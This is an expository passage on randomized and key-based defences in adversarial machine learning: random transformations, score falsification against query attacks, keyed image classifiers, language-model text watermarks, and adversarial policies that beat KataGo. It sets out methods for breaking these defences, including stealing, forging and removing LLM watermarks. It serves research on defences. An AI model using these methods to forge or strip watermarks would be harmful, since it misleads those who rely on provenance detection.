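Suppose one change to the image raises the loss by 3 under half the transformations and lowers it by 1 under the other half. A second change raises it by 4 under the first half and lowers it by 6 under the other. An attacker who tested only one transformation, from the first half, would choose the second change. Averaged over all the transformations, the first change raises the loss by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so the attacker should choose the first. The random error in an estimate of this average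 shrinks with the square root of the number of transformations drawn, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth of the error from a single draw.

In game-theoretic terms, the attacker seeks a best response to a known mixed strategy, as local best response does in poker. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the method reduces the accuracy of networks defended by random transformations to 0%. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), many defences that add random noise also became ineffective. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) explains that, after 2018, researchers who proposed a random defence had to check that it did more than disrupt the attacker's gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test* warns that the usual list of checks can be misleading.

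The Barrage, for example, seemed to hold up when its designers tested it with expectation over transformation. But some of its transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no usable gradient, so its designers had used an approximation. Sitawarin and colleagues found that this approximation was ineffective and had made the defence look stronger than it was. They built a stronger attack that used exact gradients wherever these were available.

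*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites 29% accuracy for the Barrage against a tailored attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It still counts the Barrage among the few defences that had remained somewhat robust to such attacks.

### When a random choice helps

Suppose a classifier chooses among three transformations with equal probability, and an attacker who knows which one it will use can alter an image to fool it. If the classifier always used the same transformation, the attacker would always succeed. With a random choice, the attacker's chance of success depends on how many of the three transformations a single altered image can defeat.

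If one altered image fools two of the three transformations, it succeeds two times in three. An attacker who submits it three times has a 1 − (1/3)³ = 26/27, or about 96%, chance of succeeding at least once. If no altered image fools more than one transformation, the attacker's chance is one in three per try, but still 70% within three tries. The last column of the table shows the result when the classifier instead applies all three transformations and takes a majority vote.

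| Transformations one altered image can fool | Attacker's success in one try | Success within three tries | Success against a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 96% | 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A random choice therefore helps only to the extent that the options fail on different images. Expectation over transformation searches for an alteration that fools as many of the options as possible. It often finds one because models tend to err on the same inputs, which is also why attackers find substitute models useful. Adding more transformations increases the number of possible sequences, but it doesn't help if the same altered image fools most of them.

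Whether a one-in-three chance is low enough depends on how much the attacker loses by failing. If the attacker gains v from a success and loses c from a failure, an attempt that succeeds with probability s is worthwhile on average when sv is greater than (1 − s)c. At s = 1/3, v must be more than twice c. A terrorist caught at a police checkpoint loses a great deal and may get no second chance. Someone uploading banned pictures from throwaway accounts loses almost nothing by failing, so a random defence mostly just delays them.

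The operator could limit the number of submissions or use the same random draw each time the system receives the same image. Repeating the draw requires a secret that the system reuses, and the attacker may be able to get a new draw by changing one unimportant pixel.

### Random choices and votes

In 2020, Rafael Pinot and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, some randomized classifier outperforms any given deterministic one. Their proof assumed that the attacker is penalized for altering images. In 2023, Lucas Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues showed that without such a penalty, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any given randomized one in tasks with two labels.

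For example, suppose a filter has three detectors that label images as banned or allowed. It could pick one detector at random, or it could run all three and block an image if at least one, at least two or all three call it banned. Suppose also that an attacker can alter a banned image to fool m of the three detectors, but no more. The random filter lets the image through with probability m/3. The "at least one" rule lets it through only if m is 3, the "at least two" rule if m is 2 or 3, and the "all three" rule if m is 1, 2 or 3. So m of the three fixed rules fail, and their average failure rate is also m/3.

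The same count applies to allowed images that someone has altered to look banned. Over any collection of images, the random filter's failure rate therefore equals the average of the three rules' rates, so at least one rule fails no more often than the random filter. Resubmitting an image also doesn't help an attacker against a fixed rule.

A designer who prefers the random filter needs some other reason. One is that running every detector takes more computing time, which may be impractical if there are hundreds. Another is that a random defence may make a successful alteration harder to find, since the argument considers only whether one exists. Randomized smoothing also relies on a vote among copies with random noise, so the attacker never faces just one copy.

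### Attackers who learn from the answers

Much recent work concerns attackers who don't have the model and must learn from its answers. Many classifiers return a score for each label. The margin is the difference between the top two scores, and it falls to zero just before the label changes. Square Attack, one of the strongest methods of this kind, changes random square patches of an image and keeps each change that lowers the margin. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports that Square Attack, with 2,500 queries per image, reduced one undefended model's accuracy from 100% to 1.6% on 1,000 photographs that the model had originally classified correctly.

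A defender can interfere by falsifying the scores without changing the label. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all of the model's raw scores by a random positive number m, with a new m drawn for each query. The labels stay in the same order, so accuracy does not fall. But the margin is also multiplied by m, so a change to the image may appear to lower the margin only because m happened to be small.

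On one CIFAR-10 model, Square Attack succeeded on every image without the defence and on 43% when the defence drew m from between 0.5 and 1,000. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence but not the value of m, and who repeated each query and averaged the answers. This attack succeeded on 43% to 55% of images with ten repetitions, depending on the range of m, and on 62% to 76% with 25 to 100 repetitions. The researchers acknowledge that enough repetition could eliminate the effect of the randomness, but argue that the attack then needs more queries and is easier to detect.

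An attacker who knows this design has a better option than averaging. Suppose the three highest raw scores are 6, 4 and 1. If m is 0.5, the user sees 3, 2 and 0.5, and the margin is 1. If m is 10, the user sees 60, 40 and 10, and the margin is 20. But the margin divided by the difference between the first and third scores is 0.4 in both cases, because m cancels out. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the margin does, so the attacker could try to lower the ratio instead of the margin and would see no random variation.

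Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled raw scores, so the attacker can calculate the ratio from a single answer. If the service returned only probabilities, their logarithms would give the same ratio, unless a large m made the smaller probabilities round to zero. The attacker doesn't know the random draw but can still get the ratio needed for the attack. The success rates that Dashtbani and colleagues report for averaging are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would withstand this attack.

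### A defence whose designers rejected randomness

Fu and colleagues propose a different way to falsify the margin, and they considered both a random and a deterministic version. They divide the possible margins into intervals of width τ. If an interval starts at b and the true margin is b + d, the system reports either

b + hτ + (1 − h)d or b + hτ − hd,

where h is a number between 0 and 1. Within an interval, the first value rises as the true margin rises, but the second falls.

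In the main tests, τ was 6 and h was 0.3. A true margin of 8 then becomes 9.2 or 7.2, and a true margin of 7 becomes 8.5 or 7.5. Suppose the attacker has an image with a true margin of 8 and sees 7.2. An improvement that lowers the true margin to 7 will look worse whichever value the system reports, so an attacker who accepts only lower margins will reject it.

In the random version, the system tosses a coin to choose between the two formulas. Fu and colleagues rejected this version because an attacker could repeat the same query until two different answers appeared. The larger answer would come from the first formula, which rises and falls with the true margin, so the attacker could use it to guide the attack. They estimated that seeing both answers would take five queries on average with a fair coin. The correct figure is three, because the first query always gives one answer and the other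 takes two more queries on average.

They recommend the deterministic version, in which the exact position of the margin within its interval determines the formula, so repeating a query always gives the same answer. Their experiments did not show a benefit from this. On the model that Square Attack had reduced to 1.6% accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of their tests was 61.3% with the random version and 60.9% with the deterministic one. Some of the attacks they tried reversed direction after a run of failures or sometimes accepted a worse result, but none repeated a query to expose the coin toss.

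The deterministic version has a more basic weakness. An attacker who knows τ and h can recover the true margin from a single answer and proceed as if the model had no defence. The first formula never gives a value below b + hτ, and the second never gives one above it. In the example, the interval runs from 6 to 12 and b + hτ is 7.8, so a reported margin of 7.2 must come from the second formula, and the true margin is 6 + (7.8 − 7.2)/0.3 = 8. The same method works against the random version, though none of the four attack strategies that Fu and colleagues tested uses it. The operator could prevent this only by keeping τ and h secret, and every answer would depend on the same two numbers.

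Neither defence protects a model whose weights are public. Both leave the predicted label unchanged, so an attacker with a private copy can ignore the falsified scores, find an adversarial example and submit it once. An attacker without the weights can use a method that relies only on labels, though this usually takes many more queries. The defences may still slow down such attackers, but they rely on keeping part of the design secret.

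Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), who include one of the designers of random logit scaling, argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that attackers can average away random changes to the output. They propose changing the scores deterministically so that they point the attacker in the wrong direction. In their theoretical analysis, they start with a system that returns either true or misleading scores at random, and conclude that it should never return the true ones.

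In their tests on a CIFAR-10 model, with at most 1,000 queries per image, Square Attack succeeded on 47% of images against random logit scaling and 31% against the new method. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, an older deterministic defence called AAA did better than the new method against the same attack. AAA's record is a reason for caution about such comparisons. Its designers had claimed that one version could withstand adaptive attackers, but Dashtbani and colleagues raised the success rate against it from 46% to 81% by switching direction whenever the attack stopped making progress. Fu and colleagues found much the same weakness.

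### Hiding whether a model has a defence

Some research suggests that openness itself can make a classifier less secure. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks using 181 models. Their attacker can't query the target, so they create an altered image on a substitute model and submit it once. The target may be an ordinary model or one trained or modified to resist adversarial examples, and the attacker can choose either kind as the substitute.

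Attacks generally worked better when the two matched. The table shows the percentage of images that the target misclassified under an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces that the target has a defence, the attacker uses a defended substitute and the error rate is 36.41%. Fenaux and colleagues calculated that a defender who keeps the choice of model secret should use an undefended one 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker uses, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than with disclosure.

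Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure increased the error rate in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. If the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure had no effect on CIFAR-10 and increased the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet. They conclude that revealing only whether a model has a defence can damage its security.

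Their open defender, however, reveals the result of the draw, because it has to commit to one kind of model and announce which it is. A defender who followed Kerckhoffs's principle would publish the probability of 21.53% and keep only the draw secret. The attacker would then face an error rate of 36.07% with either substitute, exactly as if the defender had published nothing. Because the game is zero-sum, publishing the right probabilities doesn't hurt the defender, as with the guard at the two terminals. The comparison shows that revealing a random choice can hurt the defender, and the principle already says to keep that choice secret.

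Part of the benefit of secrecy also has little to do with attacks. The error rates include mistakes on unaltered images, which the defended ImageNet models make more often (28.34%) than the undefended ones (24.22%). VNI-FGSM with a defended substitute added 10.62 points to the error rate of undefended models and 8.07 to that of defended ones. Counting only these added errors, the defended models do better against either substitute, so the defender has no reason to mix in undefended ones and loses nothing by disclosing this. With the same recalculation for the other games, disclosure still hurts the defender in only four of the 18, by at most about 0.27 points. A defender may reasonably care about all errors, but then much of the gain comes from occasionally using a more accurate model.

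A larger effect in the same experiments supports testing against informed attackers. Earlier studies had used only undefended substitute models, even when the target had a defence. On CIFAR-10, the VNI-FGSM attack raised the error rate of defended models by 3.4 points when the substitute was undefended and by 17.2 points when it was defended. The lower figure was accurate for an attacker who didn't know about the defence, but it made the models look safer than they would be once the defence became known.

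Fenaux and colleagues reply that attackers usually don't have the target's weights, and that secrecy often helps in practice. An operator can gain something by staying silent, but the secret has only two possible values, and an attacker who can submit two images can make one with each kind of substitute. Fenaux and colleagues expect larger gains from mixing several defences that fail on different images, though they did not test this. Such a mix would meet the condition in the example with three transformations, and the operator could publish the probabilities.

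## Fixed secret keys in image classifiers and text watermarks

Some designers have copied ciphers more directly by publishing the algorithm and using a fixed secret key instead of drawing new random numbers each time. They can train an image classifier on images scrambled with the key, and a company can recognize its own model's text by a pattern that depends on the key. But an opponent can collect many outputs produced with the same key, so the key has to meet Carlini and colleagues' condition that queries reveal nothing about it.

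### A secret order for the pixels

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) cites Kerckhoffs's principle and proposes a classifier with a secret key. The key is a fixed order in which the system rearranges the pixels of every image before passing it to the network. The designers train the network on images rearranged in the same order. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784! possible orders, or about 2⁶⁴¹³, which is too many for anyone to try them all.

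Taran and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the training images and can see the label the system gives to any image, but nothing inside the system. They concede that an attacker who could also see the rearranged images would easily find the key, for instance by sending in a black image with one white pixel and seeing where that pixel goes.

A strong attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made an ordinary network misclassify practically every handwritten digit. With the secret order, the error rate under three versions of this attack was between 9% and 15%. Under a quicker one-step attack, the error rate was 92% without the secret order and 18% with it. The defence also raised the error rate on unaltered digits from 1% to between 1.4% and 3%. All these attacks rely on gradients, and Taran and colleagues left other kinds to future work.

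### Attackers who don't need the key

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested the secret order on CIFAR-10 photographs against Square Attack and two other attacks that use the classifier's scores. They also tested their earlier defence, which shuffles pixels only within small blocks, and a new defence with nine keys. The last three columns show how often each attack succeeded.

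| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | SPSA | NATTACK | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.45% | 100% | 99.64% | 99.19% |
| Secret order for all pixels | 65.16% | 99.70% | 99.40% | 98.80% |
| Secret order within blocks | 91.84% | 99.71% | 99.90% | 98.86% |
| Nine keys | 95.56% | 8.90% | 1.73% | 0.82% |

With a single key, the defence gave practically no protection. Once the designer has fixed the key, the classifier is an ordinary function that turns images into scores, and the attacker can attack that function without knowing how it scrambles the pixels. Unlike a codebreaker, who needs the key or something equivalent to read messages, the attacker only needs to cause a wrong answer, so the defence can fail even if the key never leaks.

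The good results with nine keys may depend on which scores the attacker sees. Nine networks vote on the label, but users see only one network's scores. That network shuffles pixels within 16 × 16 blocks, while the other eight use 2 × 2 blocks and may not share its weaknesses. When all nine networks used 2 × 2 blocks, SPSA succeeded on 58% of images instead of 9%. An attacker who knew the design could ignore the scores and watch how the final label changes, but AprilPyone and Kiya did not test this.

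### Replacing the secret step

A public design would include the trained weights, which Taran and colleagues keep hidden. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports that shuffling pixels within blocks withstood several informed attackers, including one who averaged over 30 guessed keys. But in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) reduced the defended classifier's accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images to 0%, using the weights and the training images but not the key.

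This attacker trains a replacement for the secret shuffling step instead of looking for the key. The published network stays fixed while the replacement learns to turn the training images into inputs that the network labels correctly. Together they form a complete classifier with usable gradients, and adversarial examples for it also fool the real one. With the weights public, the labels of the training images were enough to train the replacement, although Taran and colleagues had argued that nobody could do so without seeing the rearranged images. Attacks prepared on other networks had left the block-shuffling defence with 69% accuracy under one common limit on the size of the changes, so a test that used only those attacks would have missed the weakness.

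Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed classifier. For each image, it trains a tiny network to predict each pixel's colour from its position, stops the training early, and classifies the image from the values in the network's middle layer. The key is a secret 64-bit seed that determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. The classifier was 93% accurate with the right key. With 100,000 wrong keys, it averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%.

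Guessing the key therefore did not help, but other attacks worked better. Adversarial examples from one ordinary network left the classifier's accuracy at 82%. Combining examples from 23 networks lowered it to 37%, and using a trained replacement for the secret step lowered it to 35%. Under a different limit on changes to the image, the lowest accuracy was 61%. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the classifier is robust. That caution seems justified, because accuracy kept falling as they tried better attacks.

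### More than one key

*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), by Taran's group, presents a successor with several keys, called key-based diversified aggregation. It sends each image through several channels. Each channel breaks the image into coarse and fine patterns, much as JPEG compression does, and flips the signs of some of them according to its own key. A separate network classifies each channel's output, and the system adds up the scores. The attacker may know all of this except the keys, and can see only the final label.

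Attacks prepared on a copy with different keys succeeded on at most 0.5% of images. The researchers also queried the system directly with OnePixel, an attack that changes between one and five pixels, and the error rate stayed close to that for unaltered images. However, the system also has a filter that replaces any pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours. OnePixel tends to produce such pixels, so the filter may explain much of this result. In other tests, attacks prepared on one unprotected network rarely fooled another, so the low success rate of transferred attacks is weak evidence that the keys protect the system. The researchers did not determine how hard it would be for an attacker to learn the keys.

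MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, accept that informed attackers can bypass the older block-shuffling defence. Their version trains only the first and last layers of a public network for each key, so replacing a key takes fairly little computation. The secret now includes the weights of those layers. For each image, the defence picks one of five keys at random. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80% to 72% on unaltered images, and attackers who trained copies with guessed keys succeeded at most 15% of the time. But these attackers prepared their images on their own copies, whereas the earlier defences had failed against direct queries. MaungMaung and colleagues say the method needs further testing against adaptive attacks.

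Extra keys can limit the damage if one leaks. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), a system with four keys stayed accurate against an attacker who knew one of them, while systems with a single key lost much of their accuracy once that key leaked.

Researchers still propose fixed keys. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector with one secret string of bits and assumes that the attacker knows everything else. In the paper, the attacker treats the string as random and considers how the defender might have generated it. This model of the attacker would be complete if the detector drew a new string for each image, but with a fixed string, an attacker may also be able to use each of the detector's answers to rule out some possible strings.

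### A different key for each device

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) propose Sitatapatra, a system that uses keys for the more modest purpose of stopping an attack on one device from working on another. Suppose a company sells cameras with the same classifier to homes and banks. A criminal can buy a home camera, find an image that fools it and use the image at a bank. To prevent this, Sitatapatra gives the bank's camera a different key.

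The key restricts the network's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. One of the keys they tested requires every activation x to satisfy

2x² + 3x + 5 < 6.

The designers train the network so that ordinary images rarely break this rule, and any image that breaks it sets off an alarm. An activation of 0.2 gives 5.68 and passes, while 0.4 gives 6.52 and sets off the alarm. A second part of the system uses the key to scale the network's internal signals, which makes networks with different keys less alike.

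Shumailov and colleagues created altered images on one network and tested them on a second network with a different key. Without an attack, the second network was 93.6% accurate on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Second network's accuracy | Images that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One small step | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| 50 small steps | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| DeepFool, which seeks the smallest effective change | 77.3% | 7.6% |
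| Carlini–Wagner | 20.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's claim to detect more than 95% of all adversarial examples on this network is true only of the Carlini–Wagner attacks. Many images from the other attacks in the table fooled the second network without being detected.

There may also be fewer useful keys than the formula suggests. Activations in these networks normally can't be negative, so the rule above amounts to a ceiling of about 0.28, and another key that Shumailov and colleagues tested, 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6, amounts to a ceiling of about 0.22. They found that attacks prepared on the network with the 0.22 ceiling transferred almost without loss to the one with the 0.28 ceiling. They suggest a separate key for each bank and perhaps several dozen for the mass market, since training a network for every cheap camera would be impractical.

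Shumailov and colleagues say that Sitatapatra follows Kerckhoffs's principle, except that someone who can query a device can still find adversarial examples for that device. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the idea, recommends changing the key if an attacker works it out. In Sitatapatra, changing the key means retraining the network.

### How a key marks text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the output of a language model. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculate a probability for each possible next token. Several tokens are often reasonable choices, so a program can use a secret key to influence which one the model picks.

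John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a widely studied text-watermarking scheme in 2023. Before each token, the program combines the key with one or more of the preceding tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens more likely. The lists look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same lists.

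Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the program multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens had a total probability of 50%, that total rises to 88%. If a single red token had a probability of 99%, the green total rises only from 1% to 7%. The watermark is therefore weak where the text is predictable, as in a famous quotation.

To check a text, the key holder reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the count is

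z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

standard deviations above what one would expect from an unmarked text. With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance roughly once in 100 million texts. The check doesn't require the language model itself.

Google DeepMind described its watermarking scheme, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024 and released the code. The method is public, but each operator keeps its own keys secret. To choose each token, the program draws many candidates from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. In each round, the key and the preceding four tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every candidate. The candidate with the higher value wins each match, and ties are broken at random. The detector checks whether the text's tokens have unusually high values overall.

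A tournament with a single match shows how this preserves the model's probabilities on average. Suppose the model chooses word A with probability 0.6 and word B with probability 0.4, and the program draws two candidates. If A has the value 1 and B has 0, A wins unless both candidates are B, so its probability is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If A has 0 and B has 1, A wins only when both candidates are A, so its probability is 0.6² = 0.36. If both words have 0 or both have 1, A's probability stays at 0.6. These four cases are equally likely over all possible keys, so A's average probability is (0.84 + 0.36 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.6.

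Google tested the scheme on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini models and found no significant difference in how users rated marked and unmarked text.

### Learning the word preferences

This example averages over keys, but an operator reuses the same key. If that key favours B after a particular four tokens, B follows them 64% of the time instead of 40% across the operator's responses. Someone who sees enough responses can notice the preference without finding the key. Kirchenbauer's lists have the same weakness, and lists based on shorter contexts are easier to learn because those contexts recur more often.

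*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), by Nikola Jovanović and colleagues, shows that this is a practical problem. For less than $50, they collected about 30,000 responses from a watermarked model and used them to estimate the word preferences of several schemes in the Kirchenbauer family, including some that researchers had considered safe. They could then write text that the detector wrongly attributed to the model, or remove the watermark from its real output. Both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Forgery may be the more serious problem, since it can make a company appear responsible for text that its model did not generate.

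A later attack, described in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), used 10,000 watermarked texts from each of two fairly small models, OPT-2.7b and Llama3-8b. It combined the estimated preferences with a paraphrasing program to remove the marks. In eight reported results, the detector caught at most 3% of the rewritten texts when set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, so it did little better than chance. Paraphrasing alone can weaken a watermark, so the estimated preferences were not responsible for the whole effect.

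Thibaud Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues reported in 2025 that the forgery methods they tested left traces in the text. A forger learns the watermark's token preferences well only for contexts that were common in the sample, so the forged mark is uneven in a way that a genuine one isn't. The key holder can test for this unevenness if the text is long enough. The test doesn't help when someone has removed the watermark, and a forger with a larger sample would presumably leave fainter traces. Google's paper on SynthID-Text lists theft of the watermark, forgery and removal among the limitations of such schemes.

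### A watermark that gives observers nothing to learn

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed in 2023 that a fixed key doesn't have to leak in this way. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked output from unmarked output, even after sending the model many prompts of their choice.

Their scheme uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a key and an input and returns a number. The same input always gives the same number, but to anyone without the key, the numbers for different inputs look like independent random draws. The program first converts the model's tokens into bits, so that each step is a choice between 0 and 1. It begins a response with fresh randomness and keeps track of how improbable the text so far was. Once the text is improbable enough, the program stores it as a block r. For each later bit i, it calculates

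u = F(key, r, i),

a number between 0 and 1, and writes a 1 if u is no greater than the probability p that the model gave to a 1.

If u were truly random, this would produce a 1 with probability exactly p, the probability the model assigned. But the key holder can recalculate every u and check whether the 1s tend to fall where u is low. One way is to score each 1 as −ln u and each 0 as −ln(1 − u). Unrelated text averages 1 per bit. Where p is 0.5, marked text averages 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Where the model is certain of the next bit, marked text also averages 1 and adds no evidence.

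The proof has two steps. The first treats F as a table of truly random numbers. Each bit then has exactly the right probability unless the program uses the same entry twice, which happens only if two responses have the same block r. If the program waits until the block has a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance of any repetition among a billion responses is less than 1 in 10²⁰. This holds even if someone sends the same prompt a billion times, because fresh randomness at the start of each response produces a new block.

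The second step replaces the table with the real function. As with the short seed in matching pennies, an efficient observer who could now distinguish marked text from unmarked text could also distinguish the function from a random table. That is impossible if one-way functions exist and the designer has built the function from one. The proof also rules out any efficient method of learning the marking rule from outputs, because such a method would distinguish marked text from unmarked text.

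The proof does not guarantee that the mark survives editing. Changing one word in the block r changes every u that depends on it, so the detector no longer finds the pattern. Someone who paraphrases the whole text can remove the mark without learning anything about the key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir also proved that users can remove any undetectable watermark by sending enough queries, if they can make the model continue text of their choice. The definition assumes that the observer has no access to the detector. If the public could use it, someone could keep rewriting a text until the detector stopped finding the mark.

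SynthID-Text makes the opposite compromise by using a context of four tokens. An edit affects only the next few tokens and leaves much of the watermark intact, but the same four-token sequences recur often enough for observers to learn from them. Christ and Gunn eased this tradeoff in 2024 with an undetectable scheme based on error-correcting codes. The scheme survives a limited rate of random changes but isn't guaranteed to survive a complete rewrite.

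### When a fixed key stays secret

Modern ciphers reuse keys safely much as the undetectable watermark does. They typically combine the key with a new number for each message, so two identical messages look unrelated when encrypted. The number can be public as long as it doesn't repeat. The block r serves the same purpose in the watermark, where anyone can read it in the text but it practically never occurs twice. A key leaks when the system applies it to the same input repeatedly and the results show a consistent preference, as with the green lists. It leaks faster when the results depend on it directly, as with the fixed vector that Carlini and colleagues recovered with one query.

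It is hard to see how a classifier could use the same method. A language model often has several acceptable next words, so a key can be used to choose among them without changing the probabilities. A classifier usually has one correct label for an image and must return it whatever the key is. A designer could combine the key with the image to produce different internal noise for each image, but the attacker would still look for alterations that work under most of the noise, as with the random transformations.

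## Go programs beaten by a repeatable strategy

KataGo plays Go far better than any person. Its code and trained weights are public, and it makes some of its choices at random. Researchers trained a weak opponent that beat it in 97% of games by steering it into one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. The opponent didn't need to know KataGo's next move, because nearly all of KataGo's likely moves failed to correct the mistake.

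### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Both players see the whole board, so a perfect Go player wouldn't need to be unpredictable, unlike a perfect player of poker or matching pennies. Some fixed strategy does as well as possible even against an opponent who knows it, but nobody can compute that strategy for a full-sized board.

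David Wu introduced KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). It learned by playing against itself, with a neural network guiding a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The search then builds a tree of future positions. Each visit follows a path through the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. At KataGo's own turns, the path follows the move with the highest value of

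v + αp √(N − 1) / (1 + n).

Here v is the average estimate for the positions examined after that move, p is the network's probability for the move, and n is the number of visits to the move. N is the number of visits to the position where the move is made, and α is a constant. The search therefore concentrates on moves that look good but sometimes tries ones it has rarely visited. On the opponent's turns, it applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

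### Where the randomness enters

KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, shows two main places where chance affects play. Before the network evaluates a position, the program rotates or reflects the board at random. The network's estimates can differ slightly between orientations, which can change the course of the search. When the search ends, KataGo draws its move at random, with probabilities proportional to

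n^(1/τ),

where τ is a setting called the temperature. Unless the user fixes the seeds, KataGo picks new ones at random.

By default, the temperature starts at 0.5 and falls towards 0.1 as the game goes on. Suppose one move has 300 visits and the only alternative has 100. At a temperature of 0.5, KataGo plays the less-visited move 10% of the time. At 0.1, it does so about once in 59,000 draws. Later in the game, the random draw therefore matters only when the search has visited two moves about equally often.

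These defaults apply to one of KataGo's interfaces. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) played most of the games in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* through another, so the temperatures may have been different. But they describe both the search and the final choice of move as random, and note that KataGo selects board orientations at random by default. Their attacks therefore worked against a program that was already making random choices.

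### Training a weak player to beat a strong one

Wang and colleagues trained a separate network, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had to follow the rules of Go. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read KataGo's weights or use them to compute gradients. Its own weights started out random, partly so that training would find weaknesses in KataGo instead of simply producing a stronger Go player.

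The adversary learned only from its own moves. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it drew a reply from KataGo's network rather than its own. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games. The last stages used the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

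The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by exploiting the way games end. A game of Go is over when both players pass, and this adversary induced KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new match. They then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the added rule:

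| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary itself ranked at about the level of a novice in more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it. Like the attackers in poker, it gives a lower bound on how exploitable its target is.

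### A ring that looks safe

The adversary first builds a small group that appears dead, meaning KataGo could capture it. As KataGo surrounds this group, KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere, and finally captures the whole ring.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary began building the bait on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

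The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which recolouring one or two stones broke the ring but barely changed the state of the game. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu hypothesizes that information about liberties travels through the network as if around the ring, and the network doesn't detect when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play provided little training on them.

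### Why a new seed does not help

Each of the 1,000 games at 4,096 visits used new random seeds, so the games also tested whether new randomness protects KataGo. KataGo won 27 of them.

A random draw can only choose among the moves that the search has visited, and it strongly favours those with the most visits. For example, the search might visit one move elsewhere 600 times, another move elsewhere 300 times, and the move that would save an endangered ring 100 times. At a temperature of 0.5, KataGo would save the ring about 2% of the time. At 0.1, the chance is about one in 60 million. Raising the temperature to 1 would increase it to 10%, but KataGo would then play moves that its search ranked lower throughout the game. Rotating the board doesn't help much either, because rotation doesn't change the ring's shape.

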